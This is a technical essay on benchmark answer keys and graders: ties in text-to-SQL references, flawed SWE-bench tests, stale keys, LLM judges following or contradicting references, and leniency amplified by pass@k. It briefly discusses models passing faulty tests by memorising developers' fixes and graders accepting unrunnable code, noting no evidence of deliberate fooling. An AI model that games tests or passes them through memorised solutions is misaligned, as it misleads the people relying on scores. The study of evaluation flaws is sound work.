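Many benchmark references could have this problem. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, counted 255 references with `LIMIT 1` in BIRD's development set and 171 in Spider's, about one in six in each. Other constructions can also return an arbitrary row. For example, one Spider reference groups rows by country and returns only one of each country's languages. Including these raises the share to 21% for BIRD and 23% for Spider. These figures cover references that could run into a tie, whether or not the test data contain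 one.

To measure the effect of ties, Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote the references to return every tied row, fixed the faulty grouping, and graded the new versions against the originals. With a perfect key, all of them would pass. The rewritten set scored 92.3% on Spider and 96.9% on BIRD, so about 80 of the 206 changed references failed on Spider and 48 of the 252 on BIRD. A system that always returned every tied row could therefore lose up to 8 points on Spider for a reasonable choice.

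The failure rate is probably higher on Spider because its grader runs each query on many generated databases, some of which contain ties, while BIRD's uses only one database. Similarly, the hospital query caused no trouble until SpotIt found a database with a repeat examination. Better test data catch more wrong programs, but they also cause false rejections over harmless ambiguities and ties.

### The cost of accepting more answers

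An obvious remedy is to store several correct answers. In July 2023, the BIRD-bench website announced that the benchmark would accept queries whether or not they accounted for ties of this kind. Pourreza and Rafiei recommend storing several reference queries when a question has several valid interpretations. Spider 2.0 seems to store several correct outputs instead, since Emergence AI counted 1,544 result files for its 547 queries.

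Each extra answer the key accepts can let a wrong program pass. The next table shows four candidate programs for the owner's original question about who ordered most often, graded with three different keys.

| Candidate | Output | Key: Ana | Key: any tied name | Key: any tied name or all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts orders, breaks the tie differently | Ben | rejected | accepted | accepted |
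| Counts orders, lists all ties | Ana, Ben, Cho | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Takes the first name in the alphabet | Ana | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Takes the last name in the alphabet | Cho | rejected | accepted | accepted |

The last two programs never count orders. The narrow key accepts one of them and rejects both good programs, while the widest key accepts all four. If a program picks one of *n* customers at random and the key accepts *k* of them, the chance of a false acceptance is *k*/*n*. Here that chance rises from one in three with the narrow key to certainty with the widest, because every customer in the table is a correct answer.

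Changing the data is better in this case. Giving Ben a second order in 2025 makes him the only right answer, so both alphabetical programs fail. But the benchmark then no longer tests how a program handles ties, so it may be worth keeping a separate query that specifies how to handle them.

Adding answers for different readings carries the same risk. Suppose a hospital has two men who match the Behçet query, one with a single examination and the other with two. Counting patients gives 2 and counting examinations gives 3, so a key that allows both readings accepts either number. If one woman also meets the other criteria, a program that counts patients but fails to exclude women returns 3 and passes.

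Running the programs on several databases reduces this risk, provided the candidate must match the same reference on all of them. If *R*₁ to *R*ₖ are the references for the different readings and *D*₁ to *D*ₘ are the databases, the grader should accept candidate *C* only if a single *R*ᵢ satisfies *C*(*D*ⱼ) = *R*ᵢ(*D*ⱼ) on every *D*ⱼ. If *C* could match a different reference on each database, the grader would accept a program that counts patients on one and examinations on the next.

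Even several reference programs cover only the interpretations of the task that someone has thought of. A key with both hospital programs would still reject a program that counted the man with the 1998 diagnosis.

### Checking a property instead of a value

When a query has many correct outputs, a grader can check whether the output has the required property instead of comparing it with a stored value. For the owner's gift, the grader would count the 2025 orders of whichever customer the program named and accept the name if

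orders(named customer) = max over all customers *c* of orders(*c*)

This accepts Ana, Ben or Cho on the four-row table and only Ben after his second order, without anyone updating a list. It also suits the NeMoEval queries that have many valid answers. For the query about colouring groups of addresses, the grader would check that addresses with the same prefix share a colour and that different groups have different colours. For the query about balancing capacity after removing a switch, it could accept any arrangement at least as balanced as the reference's, which would let a candidate do better than the expert.

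A check can pass wrong programs if the property it tests is incomplete. If the colouring check tests only that different groups have different colours, a program that gives every address its own colour will pass. Similarly, a program can pass the check that each softmax row adds up to 1 by filling each row of n cells with 1/n. Writing a complete check can take as much care as writing a reference program, and the check can also have bugs.

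A property check is also written for one reading of the query. It can test whether Ben is among the customers who ordered most often, but not whether the hospital wanted to count patients or examinations.

### SWE-bench Verified and tests written for one fix

SWE-bench Verified is a large example of an answer key built around one human solution. It has 500 tasks, each taken from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change. That change must pass all the tests in two hidden groups: those that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after.

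The tests here check conditions that a developer wrote down, rather than comparing the outputs of two programs. In principle, they could be property checks that any correct solution would pass. However, the developers wrote them to check their own fix, which passes by construction. The tests can therefore require choices that the developers happened to make but that aren't mentioned in the issue, just as a stored output can require the answer Ana when Ben is equally correct.

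In one task, a tool for drawing diagrams of Python code ignores type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A solution that shows the type hints correctly but has no function with that name fails with an import error. In another task, the developers fixed three issues at once. The task description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so a model that does exactly what the description requires fails.

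OpenAI knew about this risk when it created the benchmark in 2024. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists overly specific tests among the faults of the original SWE-bench, and the company had three experts review each of 1,699 problems before choosing the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

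The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
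| Other faults in the tests or description | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, which are more likely to have faulty tests. The 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be others among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. OpenAI develops models that the benchmark grades, so it has an interest in blaming the tests when those models fail. But its two examples are clear, and anyone can check them.

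If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room for better models to show improvement. In practice, a model could exceed this limit, because one that remembers the developers' fix can pass tests that a fresh solution would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27% of the 731). Engineers conducted a separate review and found 249 (34%). Some broken tasks have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that miss parts of the requested feature and let incomplete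 solutions pass. The engineers chose incomplete test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

Models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. Even excluding tasks whose main fault was weak tests, the engineers counted about 25% of the benchmark as broken. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 75%, but the best had reached 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with strict tests or misleading descriptions, either by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the fix, so a pass on such a task is as hard to interpret as a failure.

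### When people settle the mismatches

Human reviewers can recognize correct answers that are missing from the answer key. Pourreza and Rafiei took 102 Spider queries on which two systems had both failed and judged the systems' SQL and the reference SQL without knowing which was which. When they disagreed, each explained their verdict, read the other's explanation and could then revise their own. They judged 81.6% of the answers from one system, DIN-SQL, to be correct, compared with 67.3% of the references.

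Many of the rescued answers differed from the reference because the request allowed more than one reasonable choice. For example, one request is for the names of car makers, and the database has both a full name, "Ford Motor Company", and a short one, "Ford". The reference returns the short name and a system's query returned the full one, but a person can easily see that either is acceptable.

The two judges also created DIN-SQL. Hiding the source of each query helps, but the judges may still have recognised their own system's style or shared its assumptions. The sample also contains only queries that both systems had failed, so it overstates how often Spider's references are wrong.

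After the second round, the judges still disagreed on four of the query pairs, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the interpretation was subjective. Forcing a verdict in such cases replaces the reference author's reading with the judges', so it is more honest to label them unresolved.

Human review also takes a lot of work. The original check of SWE-bench Verified had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, for a total of about 5,100 reviews, and still left at least 82 faulty tasks among the benchmark's 500. The later audit took at least 828 more reviews for 138 tasks. Reviewing only the mismatches saves much of this work but biases the corrected score upwards.

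### Answers that go out of date

A correct answer key can also become outdated when the data change. Emergence AI examined 32 results on Spider 2.0-Snow that did not exactly match the key. It attributed 20 to changes in the data, three to databases no longer available, five to differences between database systems and only four to its own system's mistakes. In one case the number of users had risen from 465 to 467, and in another a house-price figure had changed from 6.55 to 6.8.

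These figures come from a company explaining its own system's mismatches, and some of the classifications are debatable. One of the 20 results has the right rows in a different order, and another needs data that were not available on Snowflake. A changed number doesn't prove that the stored answer is out of date, because a program with a slightly wrong filter could also return 467 instead of 465. Running the reference program on the current data would help settle this. If it also returns 467, the stored answer is out of date. But most of Spider 2.0's reference programs are not public.

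People also revise answer keys. Spider 2.0's makers updated its reference queries on 29 October 2025. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page, which misprints the year as 2024, reports that they had fixed a problem in the evaluation suite and refreshed the affected leaderboard scores. Two scores labelled Spider 2.0-Snow, one published that September and the other that November, may therefore come from different keys, so anyone comparing scores needs to know which version of the key produced each. The page also warns that scores may change slightly as the checks continue.

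The software that runs the code can also change the answer. Spider 2.0-Snow includes queries written for Google's BigQuery but runs them on Snowflake, which lacks some of BigQuery's functions. In another query, a tiny difference in decimal arithmetic moves some values across a cut-off and changes the count. Some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version, however good the model's code was.

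The usual remedy is to store a copy of the data, record the version of every library and run all programs in the same environment. The date may also need to be held constant. "How many customers ordered this year?" has the answer 3 on the shop's table in 2025, but a program that reads the date from the computer returns 0 on the same table in 2026.

Freezing is not always possible. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that comparing results needs a live or stored database, which may be unavailable when several companies share a system, when the data are spread over many sources, or when the tables keep changing. A frozen library also becomes outdated, so a model that has learned the current version may call a function the old version lacks and fail with code that would work for a user today.

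Emergence AI dealt with the problem by removing queries. Its modified benchmark, Spider2-E, keeps 524 of the original 547. It dropped 23, the same number it blamed on changed or missing data. Removing them makes scores more stable, but it also removes live data of the kind companies use, and any live databases that remain can still change.

When the data must stay live, the grader can run the reference program alongside the candidate each time, as NeMoEval does, instead of storing its output. Both programs then run on data for the same 467 users. The reference still needs maintenance, because it will stop working if someone renames a column, and it may silently return the wrong answer if a column keeps its name but changes its meaning. In one Spider 2.0 database, for example, city names replaced postal codes.

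## Language models as graders with the reference in view

A comparator works only if someone can run the code and the comparison rule can handle the output. A database may be private, an old library may no longer install, or a model may answer "Ana, Ben and Cho, so three" instead of 3. In such cases, researchers often use a language model as the grader.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of grader on general, logical and mathematical reasoning, but not on code. The benchmark has 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and each model grader is given the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. The table shows how often two graders gave the right verdict.

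| Type of answer | math-verify (fixed rules) | gpt-oss-120b (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 98.0% |
| Mathematical expression | 75.6% | 94.8% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 99.2% |
| Text | 51.6% | 91.4% |

The model's advantage is smallest on numbers, which vary least in form. On text, math-verify is only slightly better than chance, though it is designed to compare mathematical answers.

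Grading can still be hard with a reference. Yan and colleagues also collected 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. On this set, gpt-oss-120b scored 87.9%, math-verify 76.0% and GPT-4o 72.6%. A grader that rejected every answer would have scored 70.9%, since 709 of them are wrong. The set is hard for model graders because it contains only answers that divided them.

### What the grader can see

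A grading prompt can include up to five inputs, and each one lets the grader notice something different. In the shop example, they are:

| Input | What the grader can notice |
|---|---|
| Query | The owner asked about customers, so a reference program that counts orders is wrong |
| Reference program | Each customer counts once, and only 2025 orders matter |
| Reference output | The right answer for this table is 3 |
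| Candidate program | `SELECT 3` never reads the table |
| Candidate output | The program crashed, or returned names instead of a number |

The judging prompt in *LMR-BENCH*, the benchmark of functions removed from research code, includes the query, the reference program and the candidate program, but neither program's output. The grader's instructions are to look for faulty logic, mishandled edge cases and small slips such as off-by-one errors. The grader then chooses one of three verdicts (wrong logic, right logic with subtle errors, or completely correct) and gives two to four reasons.

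One of the tasks shows why the grader needs both the query and the reference. The missing function calculates the loss for DPO, a method of training language models on people's preferences. The reference multiplies its reward values by a number called beta, but one candidate divides by it. If beta is 0.1, a typical value, the candidate's rewards are 100 times too large. A grader can easily see this mistake by comparing the two programs. But the reference also handles three optional settings that the query allows the candidate to ignore, and a grader that saw only the programs might count the missing settings as an error.

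Leaving out the outputs also has a drawback. In all but one of the cases where the model grader and the human graders directly contradicted each other, the humans accepted code that the model rejected. In the exception, the model accepted code that failed to run, and an error message in the prompt would probably have prevented that.

*LMR-BENCH* suggests that its model grader rejected correct code because it judged similarity to the reference. The prompt may encourage this by describing the task as comparing two pieces of code. The human verdicts are also imperfect, because the annotators sometimes accepted unfamiliar but plausible code whose output was wrong.

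The prompt also has to define what counts as a match. Zeng and colleagues distinguish semantic equivalence from "weak" equivalence, under which two SQL queries match if they will most likely return the same results on the database in practical use. In a shop where customers rarely come back, a grader could accept a query that counts order rows instead of distinct customers under weak equivalence, but would have to reject it under semantic equivalence.

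Simplifying the programs before grading can hide mistakes. Zeng and colleagues discuss replacing the selected columns with `*`, which means all columns, so that the model compares only the rest of the query. In the shop example, this would make a program that lists years look the same as one that lists customers. They also warn that a model's verdict can change from one run to the next, so their system grades clear cases by matching text and runs the model several times on the others.

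### Code grading with and without a reference program

*MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a reference program helps models grade code they can't run. It used three sets of tasks: BigCodeBench (1,140 practical Python tasks that draw on 139 libraries), 100 competition problems from APPS, and HumanEval-X (164 introductory tasks in five programming languages).

The MCTS-Judge paper compared three ways of prompting the grader. ICE-Score puts the grading criteria in the prompt and has the model rate the code from 0 to 4, where only a 4 counts as "correct". CodeJudge prompts the model in two stages. MCTS-Judge, the paper's own method, splits the decision into smaller checks and tries several sequences of them. It favours sequences whose verdict agrees with a simulated run, in which the model traces the code line by line on test cases written by GPT-4o.

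The scores below are the percentage of correct verdicts, first with the reference program and then without it. The grader is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

| Method | BigCodeBench | APPS | HumanEval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score | 45.9 → 34.5 | 42.0 → 46.0 | 62.3 → 52.3 |
| CodeJudge | 63.9 → 41.4 | 53.0 → 47.0 | 72.1 → 57.4 |
| MCTS-Judge | 71.8 → 65.8 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 74.7 → 69.5 |

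Without the reference, CodeJudge's accuracy on BigCodeBench is 41.4%, which is worse than always giving the more common verdict, since that would be right at least half the time.

ICE-Score did better on APPS without the reference, but only by four tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance. Results for other models suggest the effect may be real. Wang and colleagues tested five models with these three methods and a plain prompt, giving 20 comparisons for each set of tasks. The reference raised accuracy in all 20 on BigCodeBench, by an average of 12 points, and in 19 of 20 on HumanEval-X, by an average of 4. On APPS it raised accuracy in 12, lowered it in six and made no difference in two. These comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same 100 problems.

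A possible explanation is that correct solutions to an APPS problem may use unrelated algorithms, and a weak grader could mistake the difference for an error. On BigCodeBench, the reference shows which library functions solve the task, and a small model may not know this. Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

A reference program can also clarify what the query means. One HumanEval-X task is to check whether two words have the same characters. The candidate sorts the letters of each word and compares the results, so it treats "aab" and "ab" as different. The benchmark counts this as wrong. The query doesn't specify whether repeated letters count, but a reference that compares the two sets of letters shows that only the distinct letters matter.

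MCTS-Judge depended less on the reference than CodeJudge did. Its average accuracy on BigCodeBench across the five models fell by 8 points without the reference, while CodeJudge's fell by 17. The simulated runs and separate checks probably supply some of the information the reference would have given.

### References that contradict what the grader knows

These comparisons assume the reference is right. Two 2026 studies changed the reference to see whether graders would follow it, and their titles suggest opposite answers. One tested question answering and the other tested tool calls, so neither used programs.

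Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions from four question-answering datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one, for example changing Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. They then had models grade two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. The grader was supposed to compare each answer with whichever reference it was given, so "Bing Russell" should pass when the reference is Bing Russell. A grader prompted to reason step by step rejected it on the grounds that the reference was incorrect.

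The team replaced the reference in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the dataset, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer. The next table shows the accuracy of four of the 13 graders on SciQ, a set of science questions where most graders did especially badly. The first figure in each cell is for the original reference and the second is for the false one.

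| Grader | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. After random swaps, it accepted only 14% of them.

The graders' own knowledge seems to be the cause. When the team replaced the reference with the grader's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed. Graders also followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly, where their beliefs were probably weaker.

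Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss after random swaps on SciQ from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so some newer models may largely avoid the problem. Reasoning before answering is not enough on its own, since a thinking model with 4 billion parameters lost 40 points on SciQ.

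### References that graders follow into error

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls in *Judges Follow the Reference*. In a tool call, an AI agent uses an outside service by calling a function with particular values, such as the ID of a vehicle it wants to rent. The grader has to decide whether each value is correct.

Nobody had written references for the graders, so the team had a separate model read the whole history of the task and write one for each value, without seeing the value the agent had proposed. In one case, the vehicle ID was 2,946 characters into a search result, but the graders saw only the first 1,000. All four graders rejected the correct ID at first, then accepted it once they had the reference.

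Ma and colleagues measured the overall effect with AUROC, the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Adding the references raised AUROC by 1.4 to 22.1 points for all four graders on all three benchmarks.

They then took references that named the correct value and replaced it with a wrong one for the same argument, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models' mistakes, all four graders accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points. AUROC ranged from 92% to almost 100% before the change and from 43% to 78% after it.

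Results differed on the third benchmark, FinTrace, where the wrong values were made by changing correct ones according to a fixed rule. Without a reference, the graders accepted these wrong values at most 11% of the time. Even when the reference gave the wrong value, acceptance rose by no more than 20 percentage points, and AUROC stayed above 80%.

A possible explanation for these results is that a reference influences the grader most when the grader has little other information. A model's training may cover who Mowgli's enemy is, but not a vehicle ID from somebody's search results. The exceptions support this explanation, because graders in question answering followed the reference more often on facts that change quickly, and graders of tool calls followed it less often on FinTrace, where they could usually recognise the wrong values without help.

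The studies also define success differently. Lee and colleagues count agreement with the false reference as correct, while Ma and colleagues count the true value as correct. A grader that always followed the reference would get full marks in the first study and fail the swap test in the second. The studies also used different graders. The largest that Ma and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for the strongest current models.

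For code, this suggests that graders will tend to follow a reference on the contents of a database, which they can't verify, but may not follow one that conflicts with what they have learned about programming. If the shop's reference program lacks `DISTINCT`, a grader that sees only the outputs has no evidence of the error, but one that also sees the query and both programs could detect that the reference counts repeat customers more than once. If a library has changed since the grader was trained, the grader may reject a correct program that uses the new version, even when the reference uses it too.

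Always following the reference is unreliable when many references are wrong, as in BIRD. A grader that sometimes overrides the reference may accept correct answers that would otherwise be marked wrong, but the score then depends partly on the grader's own judgment. A better approach is for the grader to flag suspect references separately, so that a person can check them before the verdict counts.

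### One acceptable answer, or one among many

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, conclude that a reference helps a grader when it gives the only acceptable answer, but does harm when it is one of many acceptable outputs. Their evidence comes from question answering and news summaries.

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the summaries for factual errors, and the material it was shown varied. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the grader flags and the share of correct sentences that it does not flag, with 0.5 being chance.

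| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the grader a good human-written reference summary along with the article removed most of the benefit of having the article. Kumar and colleagues think the grader treated the reference as a list of everything a summary could say. If a sentence was true to the article but covered something the reference left out, the grader reported it as unsupported.

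The reference had the opposite effect on questions with one correct answer. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.919 when the grader saw the reference answer as well as the question and the answer being graded. Some of this gain was almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the grader also caught 88% of the false answers with the reference, compared with 85% with a passage of background knowledge instead.

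This evidence gives limited support for a general rule. The harm appeared with one grader on one collection of summaries, although it recurred when the team repeated the runs. The two tasks differ in how many answers are acceptable, but also in length and in the kind of error the grader looks for. A better test would vary only the number of acceptable answers within one task.

The evidence from code contradicts the simplest version of the claim. Almost every task in the *MCTS-Judge* comparison has many correct solutions, yet the reference raised accuracy in 51 of the 60 comparisons. This may be because correct programs must do the same thing even when they look different, so a grader can work out from the reference what a correct program should return. A reference summary, by contrast, doesn't reveal what else the article contains. *LMR-BENCH*'s grader rejected correct code for differing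 from the reference, which is closer to what Kumar and colleagues found, as are the mixed results on APPS.

When grading code, a reference helps a model most if it fixes the required behaviour, as the shop's reference output of 3 does. It helps the grader accept "three customers: Ana, Ben and Cho" and reject "four customers", however the candidate phrases its answer. But a comparator that extracts the number could do the same job, so a model grader is often least necessary in these cases.

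A reference may mislead the grader when the request leaves design choices open. Suppose the shop's owner asks for "a page where staff can look up orders". The reference program searches by customer name, and the candidate searches by date. Both meet the request, but a grader that sees the reference may report the missing name search as a fault, much as Gemini flagged true sentences that the reference summary lacked. This is a prediction, since none of these studies tested such a task with code.

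For tasks like this, listing what every acceptable program must do probably helps. In a question-answering experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that stating the requirements removed more false alarms than anything else they added to the prompt, about 3.6 per error-free answer. The list should be specific to the task, because a general catalogue of 25 error types raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points in a test of instruction following. If the grader also sees a reference program, the prompt can identify the program's optional features, as the DPO query does for the three settings that a candidate may ignore.

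## Graders that accept too much or too little

Two graders that make the same number of mistakes can give a model very different scores if one mostly accepts wrong answers and the other mostly rejects right ones.

### Leniency, random error and generous standards

Leniency is a grader's tendency to accept candidates that a careful expert, applying the same standard, would reject. Measuring it requires both the share of wrong candidates that the grader accepts, *a*, and the share of correct candidates that it rejects, *r*. A grader is lenient if *a* > *r* and strict if *r* > *a*. A grader that tosses a coin accepts half of the wrong candidates, but it is neither lenient nor strict, because it also rejects half of the correct ones.

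Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, turned this lean into a single number. They had language models grade answers to trivia questions, with reference answers in view. In their simple model, a grader gives the correct verdict with probability *c*. The rest of the time it says "correct" with probability *b*, whatever the truth is. They call *b* the leniency bias. It follows that

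*a* = (1 − *c*) · *b* and *r* = (1 − *c*) · (1 − *b*)

so *b* = *a* / (*a* + *r*), and a grader with no lean has a *b* of 0.5. The last two columns below come from these formulas. They are approximate, because the model assumes that a grader recognises right and wrong answers equally well.

| Grader | *c* | *b* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
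| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B are equally accurate, but Llama is more lenient. JudgeLM accepts the fewest wrong answers of the three but is still the worst grader because it rejects so many right ones. Thakur and colleagues list *b* for eight graders, and it is above 0.5 for seven of them.

A grader's leniency depends on its error rates rather than on how many errors of each kind it makes. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are correct, and a grader accepts half of the wrong ones and rejects a tenth of the correct ones. The grader is lenient, even though it makes nine false rejections and only five false acceptances. This may be why Thakur and colleagues found that their best graders made more false rejections than false acceptances, even though those graders had a *b* above 0.5.

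A grader can apply a generous standard without being lenient. If an exam's rules give half marks for a good method with a slip at the end, an examiner who gives half marks is following the rules. Similarly, for the shop's query, "How many customers ordered in 2025?", whether a grader should accept the list of three names or the program that counts rows depends on the standard, which somebody has to choose before grading starts.

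| Standard | List of names | Row counter |
|---|---|---|
| Right information in any readable form, on this table | accept | accept |
| One correct number, on this table | reject | accept |
| Right information in any readable form, on every table | accept | reject |
| One correct number, on every table | reject | reject |

Both programs are correct under the first standard and incorrect under the last. A grader that rejects both is therefore too strict under the first standard, and one that accepts both makes two false acceptances under the last. Two verdicts are also too few to show whether a grader tends to accept too much or too little.

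Without a written standard, it is hard to tell whether a grader is too lenient or reasonably generous. One trivia question asks for five Tudor monarchs, and the human graders' rules count "Edward" as wrong because the answer is "Edward VI". GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that were incomplete in this way, some of which a quiz host might well have accepted too.

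### A grader that accepted code that could not run

Fetanat's replay study, the source of the MBPP function-name figures, was mainly about a lenient grader. It used 421 Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. Three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the answers: the base model, one trained with rewards for passing tests, and one trained with rewards from a model grader. The grader was Qwen-2.5-72B. Its prompt contained the problem, the reference solution (labelled "gold answer") and the candidate's full answer, and it had to reply with only 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

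The original study saved 32 answers per problem from each version. Fetanat later downloaded the released checkpoints (saved copies of the trained models) and generated 128 new answers per problem on different hardware. This time, most of the trained models' answers were not valid Python.

| | Base model | Trained on tests | Trained on a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers, first run | 0.39% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
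| Invalid answers, second run | 0.40% | 63.04% | 66.90% |
| Grader's pass@32, first run | 95.96% | 95.72% | 96.67% |
| Grader's pass@32, second run | 96.10% | 92.70% | 93.95% |
| Grader's pass@128, second run | 97.15% | 95.25% | 96.44% |
| Pass@128 when the code was run on tests | 44.18% | 30.17% | 28.27% |

Nearly all the invalid answers had an extra bracket or the wrong kind of bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. Python cannot run any part of a program that contains such a line. The grader still accepted 60.56% of the invalid answers from the grader-trained checkpoint, compared with 83.35% of the valid ones. More than half of the answers it accepted from that checkpoint could not run.

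Every one of these acceptances is false because these benchmarks require working functions, although the grader's prompt doesn't define "correct" and a teacher marking code on paper might forgive a stray bracket. The grader was also inconsistent about brackets. When Fetanat added one surplus bracket to base-model answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 84.1% to 60.2%, so the bracket sometimes led the grader to reject an answer but usually did not.

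With the same prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B accepted 30.4% of the grader-trained checkpoint's invalid answers, about half as many as the 72B model, so using a larger grader did not reduce this error.

The gap between 96.44% and 28.27% overstates the grader's leniency because the missing MBPP function names lowered the execution scores. The figures for invalid code are unaffected, since code that Python cannot parse is wrong whatever the tests require.

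Nobody knows what damaged the answers. The base model's answers stayed normal, so the cause did not affect every model, and the pattern of errors shows that a length limit cutting off answers was not the main cause. Damaged model files, a loading fault or a changed prompt template are all possible, but there is too little evidence in the surviving records to choose between them. The study therefore doesn't show that either kind of training caused the damage, or that the models had learned to fool the grader. Both checkpoints came from the same release process, so their failures are closer to one incident than to two.

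Fetanat recommends running every answer through Python's parser, which checks the code's grammar without executing it, and reporting the share that passes next to any score from a model grader. This simple check needs no tests and would have revealed the problem here immediately. When Fetanat also required valid syntax, the grader-trained checkpoint's pass@128 fell from 96.44% to 66.51%, while the base model's stayed at 97.15%.

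A syntax check can't show that a program is correct. The 66.51% is still far above the 28.27% under execution, though the missing function names account for some of the difference. All the wrong programs for the shop's query are valid SQL, including `SELECT 3`. A damaged model would always pass the check if it wrote meaningless but syntactically valid code.

### How many attempts magnify leniency

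Under pass@k, a lenient grader gets *k* chances to make a mistake. If every attempt is wrong and the grader accepts each one independently with probability *a*, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

With *a* = 5% and 32 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%.

| Chance of accepting each wrong answer | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 72% |
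| 5% | 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent. If a model makes the same mistake 32 times and the grader treats it the same way each time, the chance stays at 5%. The true figure usually lies between 5% and the figure for independent attempts. Fetanat's bracket experiment shows how close it can come to the latter. With an extra bracket in practically every answer, none of the 13,472 answers could run, so the correct pass@32 was zero. The grader's pass@32 was 91.92%, which means it rejected all 32 answers on about 8% of the problems. With independent verdicts, that would almost never have happened, and pass@32 would have been almost exactly 100%.

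Extra attempts also bring the grader's scores for good and bad models closer together. In the second run, the grader scored the base model 16.01 percentage points above the grader-trained checkpoint with one attempt, but 0.71 points above it with 128. When scores came from executing the code, the gap shrank less, from 22.32 to 15.91 points.

The same problem affects anyone who keeps generating programs until one passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as

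(share of answers that are wrong × *a*) / share of answers accepted

Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers to a query are right, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 1% are right, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong, even with the same grader. An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first try.

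*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows the practical effect with human-written unit tests as the grader. The researchers rewarded each correct program and penalized each wrong one that passed. A few attempts solved the easy tasks, leaving the hard ones, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. Even if generating programs took no compute, the best number of attempts would have been small.

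### Graders that reject correct code

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models grade 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The models saw the task description but no reference, because a real code reviewer seldom has one. GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

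With the same prompt, the grader was lenient for Java and strict for Python. In Thakur and colleagues' terms, *b* was 0.64 for Java and 0.39 for Python. But *c* was only 0.22 for Java and 0.11 for Python, so most of the verdicts were little better than guesses, which was a bigger problem than the leniency or strictness.

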